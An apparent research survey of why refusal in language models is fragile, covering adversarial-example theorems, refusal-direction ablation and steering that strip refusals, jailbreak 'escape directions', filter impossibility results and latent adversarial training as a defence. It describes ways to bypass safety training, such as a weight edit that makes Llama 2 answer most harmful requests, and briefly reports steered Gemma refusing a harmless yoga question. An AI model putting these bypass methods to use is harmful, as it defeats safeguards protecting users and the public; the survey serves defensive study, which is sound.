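Training can outweigh the effect of resolution. On food photographs, a ResNet-50 network trained on perturbed images at the highest resolution needed a relative change about twice as large as one with ordinary training at the lowest resolution. On AI-generated pictures, resolution had the larger effect, and the network trained on perturbed images at the highest resolution needed less than a fifth of the relative change that the ordinary one needed at the lowest.

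Turning refusal into compliance resembles a targeted attack, which must produce a particular label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' theorem about such attacks puts the extra distance needed to reach a label that occupies a fraction V₀ of the cube at about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). For a fraction of one fifteenth, this distance is 0.93 in any number of dimensions, so it should become negligible relative to the size of the cube as the cube grows.

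In practice, the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank only partly. For pictures of seeds, a targeted attack had to be 2.0 times as long as an untargeted one at the lowest resolution and 1.5 times as long at the highest. For food, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6, and for AI-generated pictures it ended slightly higher than it began. Every target label could be reached from every starting label, and even the hardest label to reach needed a change only about two and a half times as long as an untargeted attack.

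### Do wider language models flip at a smaller relative size?

Studies that steer models of different sizes disagree even about the direction of the trend. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, whose widths are 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192. The models answered multiple-choice questions that offered a refusal and a compliant answer. Steering had less effect on the larger models. A curve fitted to the results falls from about 0.21 at 7B to 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, but it has three adjustable constants and only three models to fit, so its shape means little. Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional layers of a larger model drown out the added vector, which would be an effect of depth rather than width.

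*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that steering worked better in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The average effect grew 3.4-fold but remained small. The number of steerable concepts rose from five to nine out of 23, with no further increase after 2.8 billion parameters. The concepts came from subjects such as arithmetic and geography, and the models had no safety training.

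Another problem with Ali and colleagues' comparison is that they don't report the length of their vectors relative to the activation's length. Activations get longer as models grow, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), so the same steering coefficient can be a relatively smaller push in a larger model. That study therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also reports relative strength, so that results can be compared across layers and models. Even with this correction, testing a fixed steering vector shows only how well one direction works. It gives at best an upper limit on r(q), and that limit may be looser in some models than in others.

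The concentration theorems imply that r(q) would be about 29% smaller at a width of 8,192 than at 4,096 if activations were evenly spread. A fair test would need models of several widths with the same depth, data and safety training, and an equally thorough search for the shortest flipping perturbation in each. None of these studies comes close to meeting these conditions. More dimensions make small attacks easier for images, but it isn't yet known whether the relative size of the perturbation needed to attack a language model falls, stays the same or rises with width.

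## Do other mathematical arguments show that some escape must remain?

The concentration theorems apply to any classifier but make assumptions about the data. Other arguments make assumptions about the network, or about a filter in front of it, so they could apply to language models even if activations are not spread out as those theorems require.

### Untrained networks flip easily

A single linear unit multiplies each number in its input x by the matching weight in a list w, adds up the results, and outputs the sign of the total. The shortest change to x that flips the sign is along w, and its size relative to the length of x is the absolute value of the cosine between w and x. Before training, w points in a random direction, so this value is about 1/√d in d dimensions. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 1.6%. A change of 4% is enough to flip the sign for 99% of random choices of w.

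This is the equator argument again, but with a fixed input and a random equator, so the result holds for any input, however the data are distributed. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, note that random networks are vulnerable even on tasks that some other classifier could perform robustly. They studied networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total is negative, and assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most random weights, following the gradient flips the network's answer after changing the input by at most about 1/√d of its length, ignoring logarithmic factors.

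Later work relaxed the restriction on width. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, scaled the input to length √d. The output and its gradient are then both of order 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. The network is therefore almost linear near the input, and one step of order-1 length flips the answer. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this to any fixed number of layers. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed units other than ReLU. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the direction of the attack. They note that isoperimetry explains why nearby adversarial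 examples are so common, while near-linearity also explains why simple searches find them.

Most of these theorems describe how the distance shrinks as d grows, but give no useful figure for a particular width. Bartlett and colleagues' proof, for example, requires every layer to be wider than (Cℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer, a largest width of 4,096 and C = 1, the minimum width would be more than 10^200. Such a large number comes from the method of proof, and real random networks probably become vulnerable at much smaller widths.

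*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) gives an explicit bound on the size of perturbation needed to flip a random network's output. If the first layer's weights are equally likely to point in any direction, a fixed input can be treated as a random point on a sphere, so an isoperimetric inequality applies. The argument therefore uses concentration of measure in the weights instead of the data. For networks whose units give opposite outputs for opposite inputs, with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32), some perturbation of relative size at most τ/√(d−2) flips the output. At d = 4,096, a 99% guarantee requires a relative size of 0.20. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the perturbation.

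### Training can move the boundary away

The 1.6% estimate assumes that the weights are independent of the input, but training makes them depend on it. If training turns w until its cosine with typical inputs is 0.25, flipping the answer requires a change of relative size 0.25, regardless of the number of dimensions. The distance from an input to the boundary is called the margin, and the random-network theorems don't limit how large training can make it.

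Training may also make the network less linear. Janiak and colleagues found flat regions and sudden jumps in trained language models, which suggests this. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. They also proved that random networks with enough layers compute an almost constant function, so no small change could flip the output.

Daniely and Schacham also tried their attack on networks of two to eight layers that they had trained to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The images were scaled to length 28, the square root of their 784 pixels. A change of length about 1 would flip the output of a random linear unit. For most images, gradient descent flipped the trained networks' answers with a change of a few units, or about a tenth of the image's length if "a few" means three. Ordinary training therefore seems to have left these networks somewhat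 more robust than random ones, but still easy to fool.

### Sensitivity that training leaves behind

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, identified a weakness that training fails to remove. They studied networks with one hidden layer whose data lie in a flat subspace, so that ℓ of the d input directions never occur. Gradient descent changes each hidden neuron's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. Since these inputs have no component in the ℓ unused directions, the weights there keep their random starting values, and the trained network still reacts to changes in those directions.

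If k of the m hidden neurons are active on an input and ℓ of the d input directions are unused, the gradient in the unused directions very likely has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)). With half of the neurons active and half of the directions unused, that is 0.35. Suppose d = 4,096, the input has length 64 and the network's output is 1. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of 1/0.35, or about 2.8, would bring the output to zero. That step is 0.044 times the input's length. The step size also depends on the margin, so with an output of 10 it would be 0.44 times the input's length.

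A large gradient at one point doesn't prove that a flip exists nearby, because neurons switch on and off as the input changes. Melamed and colleagues' theorem about actual flips therefore needs stronger assumptions. At this width, with half of the directions unused, it covers only networks with at most six hidden neurons, a limit they describe as a weakness of their proof technique. If two of the six are active and push towards the opposite answer, the guaranteed flip has a relative size of up to 0.75 times the network's output. The theorem also shows that one direction can flip every input in the data's subspace, with only the required length varying between inputs.

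They also proved that two simple changes to training reduce the leftover sensitivity. One is to start with smaller weights. At d = 4,096, initial weights about 90 times smaller than usual keep the gradient in the unused directions at or below 1/64, so flipping the output there would typically take a change about as long as the input. The other is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training on the data never increases the weights in unused directions, so the shrinkage accumulates. If each step removes 0.003%, a 90-fold reduction takes about 150,000 steps.

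These proofs bound the gradient, not how far an input must move before its classification changes, but experiments support them. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on digit images projected onto 32 dimensions, and on points from a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space. Starting with smaller weights moved the decision boundary farther from the data in the unused directions but had almost no effect on attacks within the data's subspace.

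The theorem is more useful for suggesting how attacks on language models might work than for proving that they are unavoidable. It would explain why a model reacts to directions that text never produces. However, the model still uses directions in which activations vary only slightly, and training can adjust its response to them. The remedies are also evidence against the claim that attacks are unavoidable, since they help without changing the number of dimensions.

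### Directions that change refusal but not meaning

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) make a more recent argument, specifically about language models, in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*. They treat all the embeddings of a harmful prompt as one long vector X. They assume that small changes to X affect the model's interpretation of the harmful meaning only along certain directions, so changes perpendicular to these preserve it. They then choose a direction in a late activation that runs from refusing to answering, and trace it back to the embeddings to find the change to X that moves the model towards answering fastest. Removing the part of this change that affects the harmful meaning leaves what they call a refusal-escape direction.

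For example, suppose a prompt consists of two numbers and only the first affects its harmful meaning. If the change that moves the model fastest towards answering is (0.6, 0.3), the refusal-escape direction is (0, 0.3). Raising the second number by 5 moves the model 1.5 units towards answering without changing the prompt's harmful meaning. In an ideal model, the refusal-escape direction would be zero for every harmful prompt, because refusal would depend only on the harmful meaning.

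Chen and colleagues split this direction into contributions from the model's components by working backwards from the output:

1. At the last activation, they split the answering direction into a part that follows the harmful meaning and a remainder. They call this remainder the terminal source.
2. At each earlier operation, they use the chain rule of calculus to trace both parts back to the operation's input.
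3. The remainder stays outside the harmful meaning. Some of the other part may now fall outside it too, and they count this leakage as that operation's contribution.
4. At the embeddings, they add up everything that has fallen outside. The total equals the refusal-escape direction exactly.

The operations are attention, the small networks that process each token, the normalization that rescales activations, and the additions to the residual stream. The decomposition is exact because it is a way of organising the chain rule. It would also hold for a model that was very hard to attack, so it doesn't show that the total is large.

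The argument that the total is hard to eliminate is about the contributions from normalization, the residual additions and the terminal source. Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, each contribution is a real-analytic function of the prompt, which means that near any point it equals an infinite sum of powers. If such a function is zero throughout a small region, it is zero throughout the connected region on which it is defined. So each contribution is either zero everywhere in that connected region or nonzero almost everywhere in it.

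To remove the refusal-escape directions completely, attention and the small networks must cancel these contributions around harmful prompts while still producing good answers to harmless ones. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that these components can't do both exactly if the two tasks require different analytic functions, because matching the first function around harmful prompts forces them to match it everywhere. The trade-off between safety and usefulness therefore depends on this condition. Chen and colleagues don't prove that every model meets it, and they acknowledge that weakening the escape directions may be enough in practice.

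A value that is "nonzero almost everywhere" can also be extremely small. If the escape direction in the earlier example were (0, 0.0003) instead of (0, 0.3), it would still be nonzero, but the attacker would have to raise the second number by 5,000 instead of 5. Nonzero individual contributions can also cancel one another. And a model could come very close to meeting two requirements that cannot both be met exactly, without contradicting the theorem. For example, the function 1/(1 + exp(−100x)) is analytic and never zero, yet it is below 10^−43 whenever x is less than −1 and within 10^−43 of 1 whenever x is greater than 1.

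Chen and colleagues' experiments measure alignment more than the size of the change. They collected 100 pairs of harmful prompts and successful rewrites for each combination of five models and five text attacks. They padded the shorter prompt in each pair with all-zero embeddings, then moved in a straight line from the original prompt to the rewrite. Many replies became harmful within the first 5% of the path. This change may not be small, because they don't give its length relative to the embeddings. Normalization may also amplify an added token while its embedding is still small, so 5% of the path can have much more than 5% of the token's effect.

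Refusal-escape directions accounted for most of the movement towards answering along these paths. However, Chen and colleagues represented harmful meaning by a single direction, the one in which changing the original prompt's representation would most shift the model between refusing and answering. Most changes in so large a space are nearly perpendicular to any one direction, so a result close to 100% is expected unless the direction of greatest sensitivity stays about the same along the path. The result also doesn't establish that the rewritten prompts preserved their meaning along the path.

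### A continuous filter must leave borderline cases

Instead of changing the model, a developer could put a filter in front of it that rewrites dangerous prompts. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that no such filter can have all three of the following properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- It preserves usefulness by leaving every safe prompt unchanged.
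- It is complete, so the harm score of every rewritten prompt is below a chosen threshold.

The theorem requires a continuous harm score and a connected space (one that does not split into separate pieces) containing both safe and unsafe prompts. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own harm score, and prompts below 0.5 are safe. The filter must leave every safe prompt unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because the filter is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, which is not safe. By the same argument, any continuous filter that leaves the whole safe region unchanged must also leave the region's edge unchanged.

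Activation space is connected, so the theorem also covers a filter that rewrites activations. Text is discrete, and for a finite set of prompts Bhatt and colleagues proved instead that a complete filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged must give some distinct prompts the same output. This is hardly a defect, since a filter that replaces a dangerous prompt with a safe one, and leaves the safe one unchanged, gives the same output for both.

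The unavoidable borderline case can be far from every prompt that matters. In the example with numbers, a filter could leave x unchanged below 0.5 and replace it with 1 − x from 0.5 upwards. This filter is continuous and fails only at exactly 0.5. If real harmful prompts cluster around 0.9, the filter moves them to around 0.1, and an attack would have to shift the original prompts by about 0.4 to reach the failure. Similarly, any model that refuses some requests and answers others has a boundary between them, but we can't infer from the boundary's existence how small r(q) is.

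Bhatt and colleagues have two results that cover more than single points, but neither gives a useful distance. One shows that the filter can't push prompts near an unchanged borderline case far below the threshold. It also gives a minimum volume for the set of near-threshold prompts, which is the volume of an n-dimensional ball whose radius depends on how fast the harm score changes. If the radius is 0.05 and n is 4,096, the ball has less than 1/10^5,000 of the volume of a ball with radius 1. A set that small could be far from almost all other points.

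The other result shows that some prompts stay above the threshold after filtering. It applies only if, near a borderline prompt, harm rises steeply in some direction but changes slowly in the directions the filter moves prompts. Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorting prompts into a grid by how indirect the request was and how much authority it invoked. One smooth filter left 68 of 82 occupied cells unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted. But it moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have reduced harm fastest, which met the theorem's condition but also made it a poor filter. A filter that could make prompts jump up to eight cells left no cells unsafe.

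The theorem does not cover such jumps because they are not continuous. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, changes to the model's design, blocklists and checks on the model's output. They note that even with a continuous filter, the borderline case is harmless if the threshold is low enough that the model's reply is a polite refusal.

### Packing features together could cause vulnerability

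Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's explanation of the flat regions assumes that a network represents more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, and they call the noise it causes between features interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it. As superposition formed, these networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

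Widening the network helps the defender if the number of features stays the same. Suppose n features have random directions in d dimensions, and the network reads each feature by measuring how far its activation extends along that feature's direction. Two random directions have a typical overlap of 1/√d. An attacker who changes only the target feature by 1 changes its reading by 1, but spreading a change of the same total length over all the features makes their overlaps add up and changes the reading by about √(1 + n/d). With 32,768 features, that is 3 in 4,096 dimensions, 2.2 in 8,192 and 1.7 in 16,384.

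*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments that varied the amount of superposition in toy models by making features more or less rare. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the evidence to image-recognition transformers, where the arrangement of features helped predict which classes were easiest to attack and whether an attack on one network would work on another. These experiments establish that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but they don't rule out vulnerability without it.

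*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that training a network to resist attacks reduced the number of features when capacity was scarce relative to the demands of the task, but increased it when the task was simple enough to leave capacity to spare. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability to attacks, such training should always reduce superposition.

The toy calculation also assumes that the attacker changes features before the network packs them together. An attacker who changes the packed activation directly can instead push along the target feature's direction, and a push of length 1 changes the reading by 1 no matter how many other features share the space. Superposition could still make such an attack easier if later layers pack features together again.

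Wider language models may also learn more features. The factor √(1 + n/d) stays the same if n grows in proportion to d, and rises if n grows faster. The extra dimensions would help the defender only if the model left some of them unused or spread its existing features farther apart.

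## Is refusal fragile because of dimension or because of how it was trained?

Refusal may be fragile because of how developers train it rather than because activation space has many dimensions. Suppose safety training makes refusal depend on a single direction, and harmful requests score only slightly higher along it than harmless ones. An attacker then only has to lower a harmful request's score by enough to close that gap, and the change needed is the same regardless of the number of dimensions.

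If width alone determines r(q), the smallest relative size of a change that flips whether the model refuses a request q, then models of the same width should be about equally fragile, but if training determines it, they should differ. A difference would show that developers have some control over how fragile refusal is. It would also be consistent with the concentration theorems, which give only an upper limit on r(q), because two models can both be below that limit and still differ.

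### How researchers find the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. After each instruction, a chat model's input contains a few formatting tokens that lead into the reply. At each of these tokens and at every layer, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate vector. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that worked best at removing refusals when ablated and causing them when added, with little other effect on the model.

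The 13 tested models have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and their developers used different kinds of safety training. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on the general-knowledge exam changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

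After a permanent edit that removes the refusal direction, the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 complied with 80%, 61% and 63% of 159 harmful requests. The larger versions are also wider, but the attack did not work better on them. This is only weak evidence against the dimension explanation, because the size of the change that ablation makes, relative to the activation, is not fixed.

Those figures are for models without a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. With Llama 2's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the rates fell to 23%, 7% and 4%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edited models no longer refuse unprompted but still follow instructions. Anyone with the weights can leave out the system prompt.

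### One direction or several?

Subtracting two averages is only one way to find a direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for one. Ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. They then extended the search to cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions in non-negative amounts, and every direction in it should control refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the least effective directions in a cone got much worse as its dimension rose.

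Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family seemed to support cones of higher dimension. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger models are wider. The 14B model has a width of 5,120, compared with 1,536 for the 1.5B model. This pattern supports the dimension explanation, since a wider model may have more directions that an attacker can use. But the larger models also have more layers and parameters, and five directions are a tiny share of 5,120.

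Subtracting a vector along any of several directions can stop a model from refusing, even if a single mechanism produces the refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation's component along one direction w exceeds a threshold, and w lies evenly between five perpendicular directions. Each of the five has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with w. Subtracting a vector along any of them would therefore stop the refusal if the vector was √5, or about 2.2, times as long as the one needed along w. All five would pass a subtraction test for refusal directions, even though the model uses only w.

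Wollschläger and colleagues also applied a stricter test, looking for pairs of directions where ablating either one leaves the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several such independent directions, though those found later were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the single direction found by subtracting averages. This suggests that refusal in this model has more than one mechanism.

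For an attacker, the number of directions needed matters more than the number that exist. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably cause and suppress it, with little gained from adding more. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and found that refusals that come from safety training needed only one. Different methods of calculation produced different single directions that worked about equally well. Refusal may still involve several directions, even though an attacker needs only one of them.

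Wang and colleagues also studied models instructed to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission. Five directions were not enough to control these refusals. Ablation hardly reduced them in Llama and made the replies incoherent in Qwen. Since both kinds of refusal occur in the same model, width cannot explain why one is so much easier to remove. However, the researchers calculated these directions from averages and from the main ways activations varied, so a direct search for effective directions might do better.

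The direction for refusal also varies with the reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of prompt, including hate speech, incomplete questions and questions that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the angles between these directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees (cosines of 0.4 to 0.6). Yet adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal.

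The differences were larger under ablation. Ablating a single category's direction removed between 0% and 74% of refusals of harmful prompts, depending on the category and the model. In Gemma, no category's direction removed more than 14%, but a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81%. Testing only the 11 separate directions would have made Gemma's refusals look robust. The mixed direction also removed 70% of refusals in Llama 3 8B and 87% in Qwen 7B. Joad and colleagues counted a refusal as removed whenever the model gave any other reply, so some of these replies may have been useless to an attacker.

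### Does written reasoning protect a refusal?

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that text can work against a change to their activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 harmful requests that the model refused without steering. They steered the model away from refusal at one layer at a time and reported results for the most effective layer.

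When the researchers kept the model's original reasoning and steered it only while it rewrote the final answer, the model complied with 39% of requests. Removing the reasoning raised compliance to 70%, so the original reasoning had been helping the model refuse. When the model wrote new reasoning while being steered, it complied with 94%. With steering turned off, the model still complied with 48% when given the reasoning it had written under steering.

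Reasoning therefore protects this model only if the attacker doesn't interfere with the reasoning itself. Someone running the model on their own machine can steer it from the first word of its reasoning, so the 94% figure applies in that case. Yang and colleagues tested only one model, and it is unclear how far the result extends to models with different reasoning training.

### Steering vectors that weaken refusal by accident

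If refusal depends on a few directions, any steering vector with a component along them will affect it, whatever the vector is for. *Steering Externalities* describes a vector that makes a model reply in JSON, a data format. In Llama 2 7B, it increased the share of replies in valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but also the share of 400 harmful requests that the model answered, from 0% to 11.5%. A second vector had a larger effect, which is less surprising because it was meant to stop models refusing harmless requests. It increased the share of the harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered from 2% to 38.5%. Both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of the reply, where a refusal normally begins.

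Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness. They tested the steered models with and without simple jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals, for instance by telling the model to open its reply with a set sentence. With jailbreaks, steering raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Without them, the changes were typically below 15 points.

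The cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicted these effects well in five of the six models, accounting for 85% to 91% of the variation in how quickly one jailbreak's success rate rose with steering strength. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, it accounted for only 2%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the fitted line implies that a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction raises the success rate by about 12.5 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular vector does. The line was steeper in larger models, but this may not be an effect of width, because the relative size of a unit of strength can differ between models.

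A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts its effect on attack success, but may not cause most of that effect. When Li and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction from each vector, the average effect shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other directions involved in refusal, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

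A better choice of direction removes much more of the effect. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used a search to choose which direction to remove from each steering vector. They wanted to restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping the intended effect of steering and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average attack success rate on harmful requests.

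| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Most of the damage to refusal therefore came from a part of the vector that contributed little to the vector's purpose. In the two Qwen models, attacks succeeded even less often than without steering, probably because the search also rewarded refusing more often than the model does when unsteered.

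These results fit the training explanation, because one well-chosen direction accounts for most of the accidental loss of refusal. But that direction differs from the one found by subtracting averages. The remedy helps developers who want to steer safely, but it does not restrict an attacker, who can choose any vector. A few refusal directions also don't explain every accidental loss, since random vectors sometimes make a model stop refusing too.

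### Same width, different training

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to train models of the same width differently. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, does this with OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a width of 2,048, and describes how concentrated refusal is by its stable rank. For each harmful prompt, take the activation and subtract the average activation for harmless prompts. We can call the result the prompt's refusal signal. The stable rank of a set of signals is

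(sum of their squared lengths) / (largest sum of squares along any one direction).

For example, four signals of length 1 that all point the same way have a stable rank of 4/4 = 1. If two point one way and the other two point in a perpendicular direction, the stable rank is 4/2 = 2. A stable rank of 1 means a single direction accounts for all the signals, and 4 means no direction accounts for more than a quarter of their total squared length. In OLMo, the stable rank was between about 1 and 3 for sets of 60 harmful prompts, far below the maximum of 60.

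Labunets traces this concentration partly to the first word of refusals. Training a model to start a reply with a certain word pushes the final activation towards that word's vector in the output layer. If almost every refusal in the training data starts with "I", almost all of these pushes share a direction. The stable rank of the first words themselves is 1 divided by the share of the most common one. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 16 if 16 different words are equally common.

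To test this, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Training stopped at the first checkpoint where a copy refused at least 60% of the questions, so the copies were about equally likely to refuse before the attack. With more varied first words, the stable rank was higher and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. All the copies had the same width, so width cannot explain the difference. But they needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%, which may have contributed.

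This was a small experiment on harmless questions, and it ablated only one direction at a time. Labunets thinks varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence.

Properties other than stable rank also matter. OLMo's developers released versions of the model from several stages of training. After the first stage of instruction training, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, but ablation removed fewer of those refusals than it did after later stages. The refusal directions and stable ranks were similar across these stages, so something else about the later training made refusal easier to remove.

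*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three kinds of safety training on three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B). The first trained the model to imitate example replies, the second to imitate replies that include reasoning about whether a request is safe, and the third, preference training, used pairs of better and worse replies. In every base model, the three methods produced different refusal directions, and the one from training with reasoning differed most from the other two.

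The trained models also responded differently to steering. Nguyen and colleagues steered two Gemma models towards refusal at the layers where the refusal direction was strongest. This lowered the success rate of text jailbreaks by 18.8 points in the model trained with reasoning, but by only 8 points in the one trained on plain replies. The preference-trained Gemma refused too many harmless requests, so they steered it towards compliance instead. Those refusals fell from 31% to 20%, while compliance with harmful requests rose only slightly.

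Training therefore affects how a model of fixed width responds to steering. But most of these tests steered towards refusal, so they don't show how little steering would remove refusal. The preference-trained models also learned from a different set of prompts, so the training method may not be the only reason they differ from the other models.

Other researchers have found refusal concentrated in individual neurons, the units of each layer's small network. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen, Wang and others in which as few as 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour. They also cite Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), who found that a single neuron was enough to bypass refusal. A neuron can only change an activation along one fixed direction, so the single-neuron result is another weakness along a single direction. Both results come from existing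 models and do not show that safety training must concentrate refusal this way.

### Spreading refusal out need not move it further away

A higher stable rank makes it harder to attack all prompts with the same vector, but r(q) allows a different perturbation for each prompt. Suppose harmful prompts fall into four equal groups, each with its own refusal direction perpendicular to the others, and every prompt has a refusal signal of relative size 0.1. The stable rank is 4, so ablating the best single direction removes the signal from only a quarter of the prompts. But an attacker who chooses a direction for each prompt can still remove every signal with a change of relative size 0.1, the same as if the stable rank were 1. Ablating all four directions would also remove the signal from every prompt, again with a change of only that size to each.

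The same-width experiments are therefore good evidence that training affects how well one attack works, but much weaker evidence about the best attack, because none of them searched for the smallest perturbation that changes whether the model refuses each prompt. In Joad and colleagues' results for Gemma, a better direction raised the share of refusals removed from 14% to 81%, so testing only a fixed set of directions can greatly underestimate how well an attack could work.

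Spreading refusal out would increase r(q) if each prompt carried several signals and any one of them was enough to cause a refusal. An attacker would then have to remove them all. Removing k perpendicular signals of relative size s takes a change of s·√k. With s = 0.05, four signals would raise the required change to 0.1, and 100 signals to 0.5. A width of 4,096 has room for 100 perpendicular directions, so extra dimensions could help the defender.

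None of these studies trained a model with that much redundancy, and even 100 signals might not be enough. If later layers combine them into a single decision to refuse, an attacker can perturb the activations there, where changing one direction may again work.

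## Does training against internal perturbations remove the weakness?

If refusal is fragile because of how developers train models, different training might fix it. The most direct approach is to perturb a model's activations during training and teach it to refuse anyway. Researchers call this latent adversarial training (LAT), where "latent" refers to the model's internal activations.

### One step of latent adversarial training

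LAT combines two opposing searches, one for the most harmful perturbation and one for weights that withstand it. For prompts xᵢ and desired replies yᵢ, such as refusals, Casper and colleagues write the problem as

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(f_after(f_before(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with each δᵢ no longer than ε.

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the loss L is high when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. A typical training step has four parts:

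1. The developer chooses where to perturb. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama models with 32 layers. They set a separate limit at each layer and perturbed only the prompt's tokens.
2. A search looks for a perturbation that makes the model misbehave. It repeatedly moves δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and shrinks δ whenever it gets longer than ε. With ε = 2, for example, δ = (3, 4) has length 5, so the search shrinks it to (1.2, 1.6).
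3. With δ still in place, the training adjusts the weights to make the desired reply more probable.
4. To protect ordinary ability, the training also includes harmless requests without any perturbation. For Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues penalised any departure from the original model's predictions on these requests.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation has a positive component along some direction w, and for one harmful request that component is 0.3. The worst perturbation points directly opposite to w and lowers the component by the perturbation's length. With ε = 0.2, the model still refuses. With ε = 0.5, the component falls to −0.2 and the model complies, so training has to rotate w or change the earlier layers until the component exceeds 0.5. If it succeeds, no perturbation shorter than ε at that layer can make the model comply with that request.

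This guarantee doesn't hold for real networks, because the search in step 2 finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one. A model can therefore do well in training even though some perturbation shorter than ε still flips its output.

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted search, which only makes the desired reply less probable. It can do this by making the model produce nonsense or by making it comply with a harmful request. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted search, which makes an example harmful reply to each request more probable and the refusal less probable. This is closer to what an attacker wants.

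### How large is the ε used in training?

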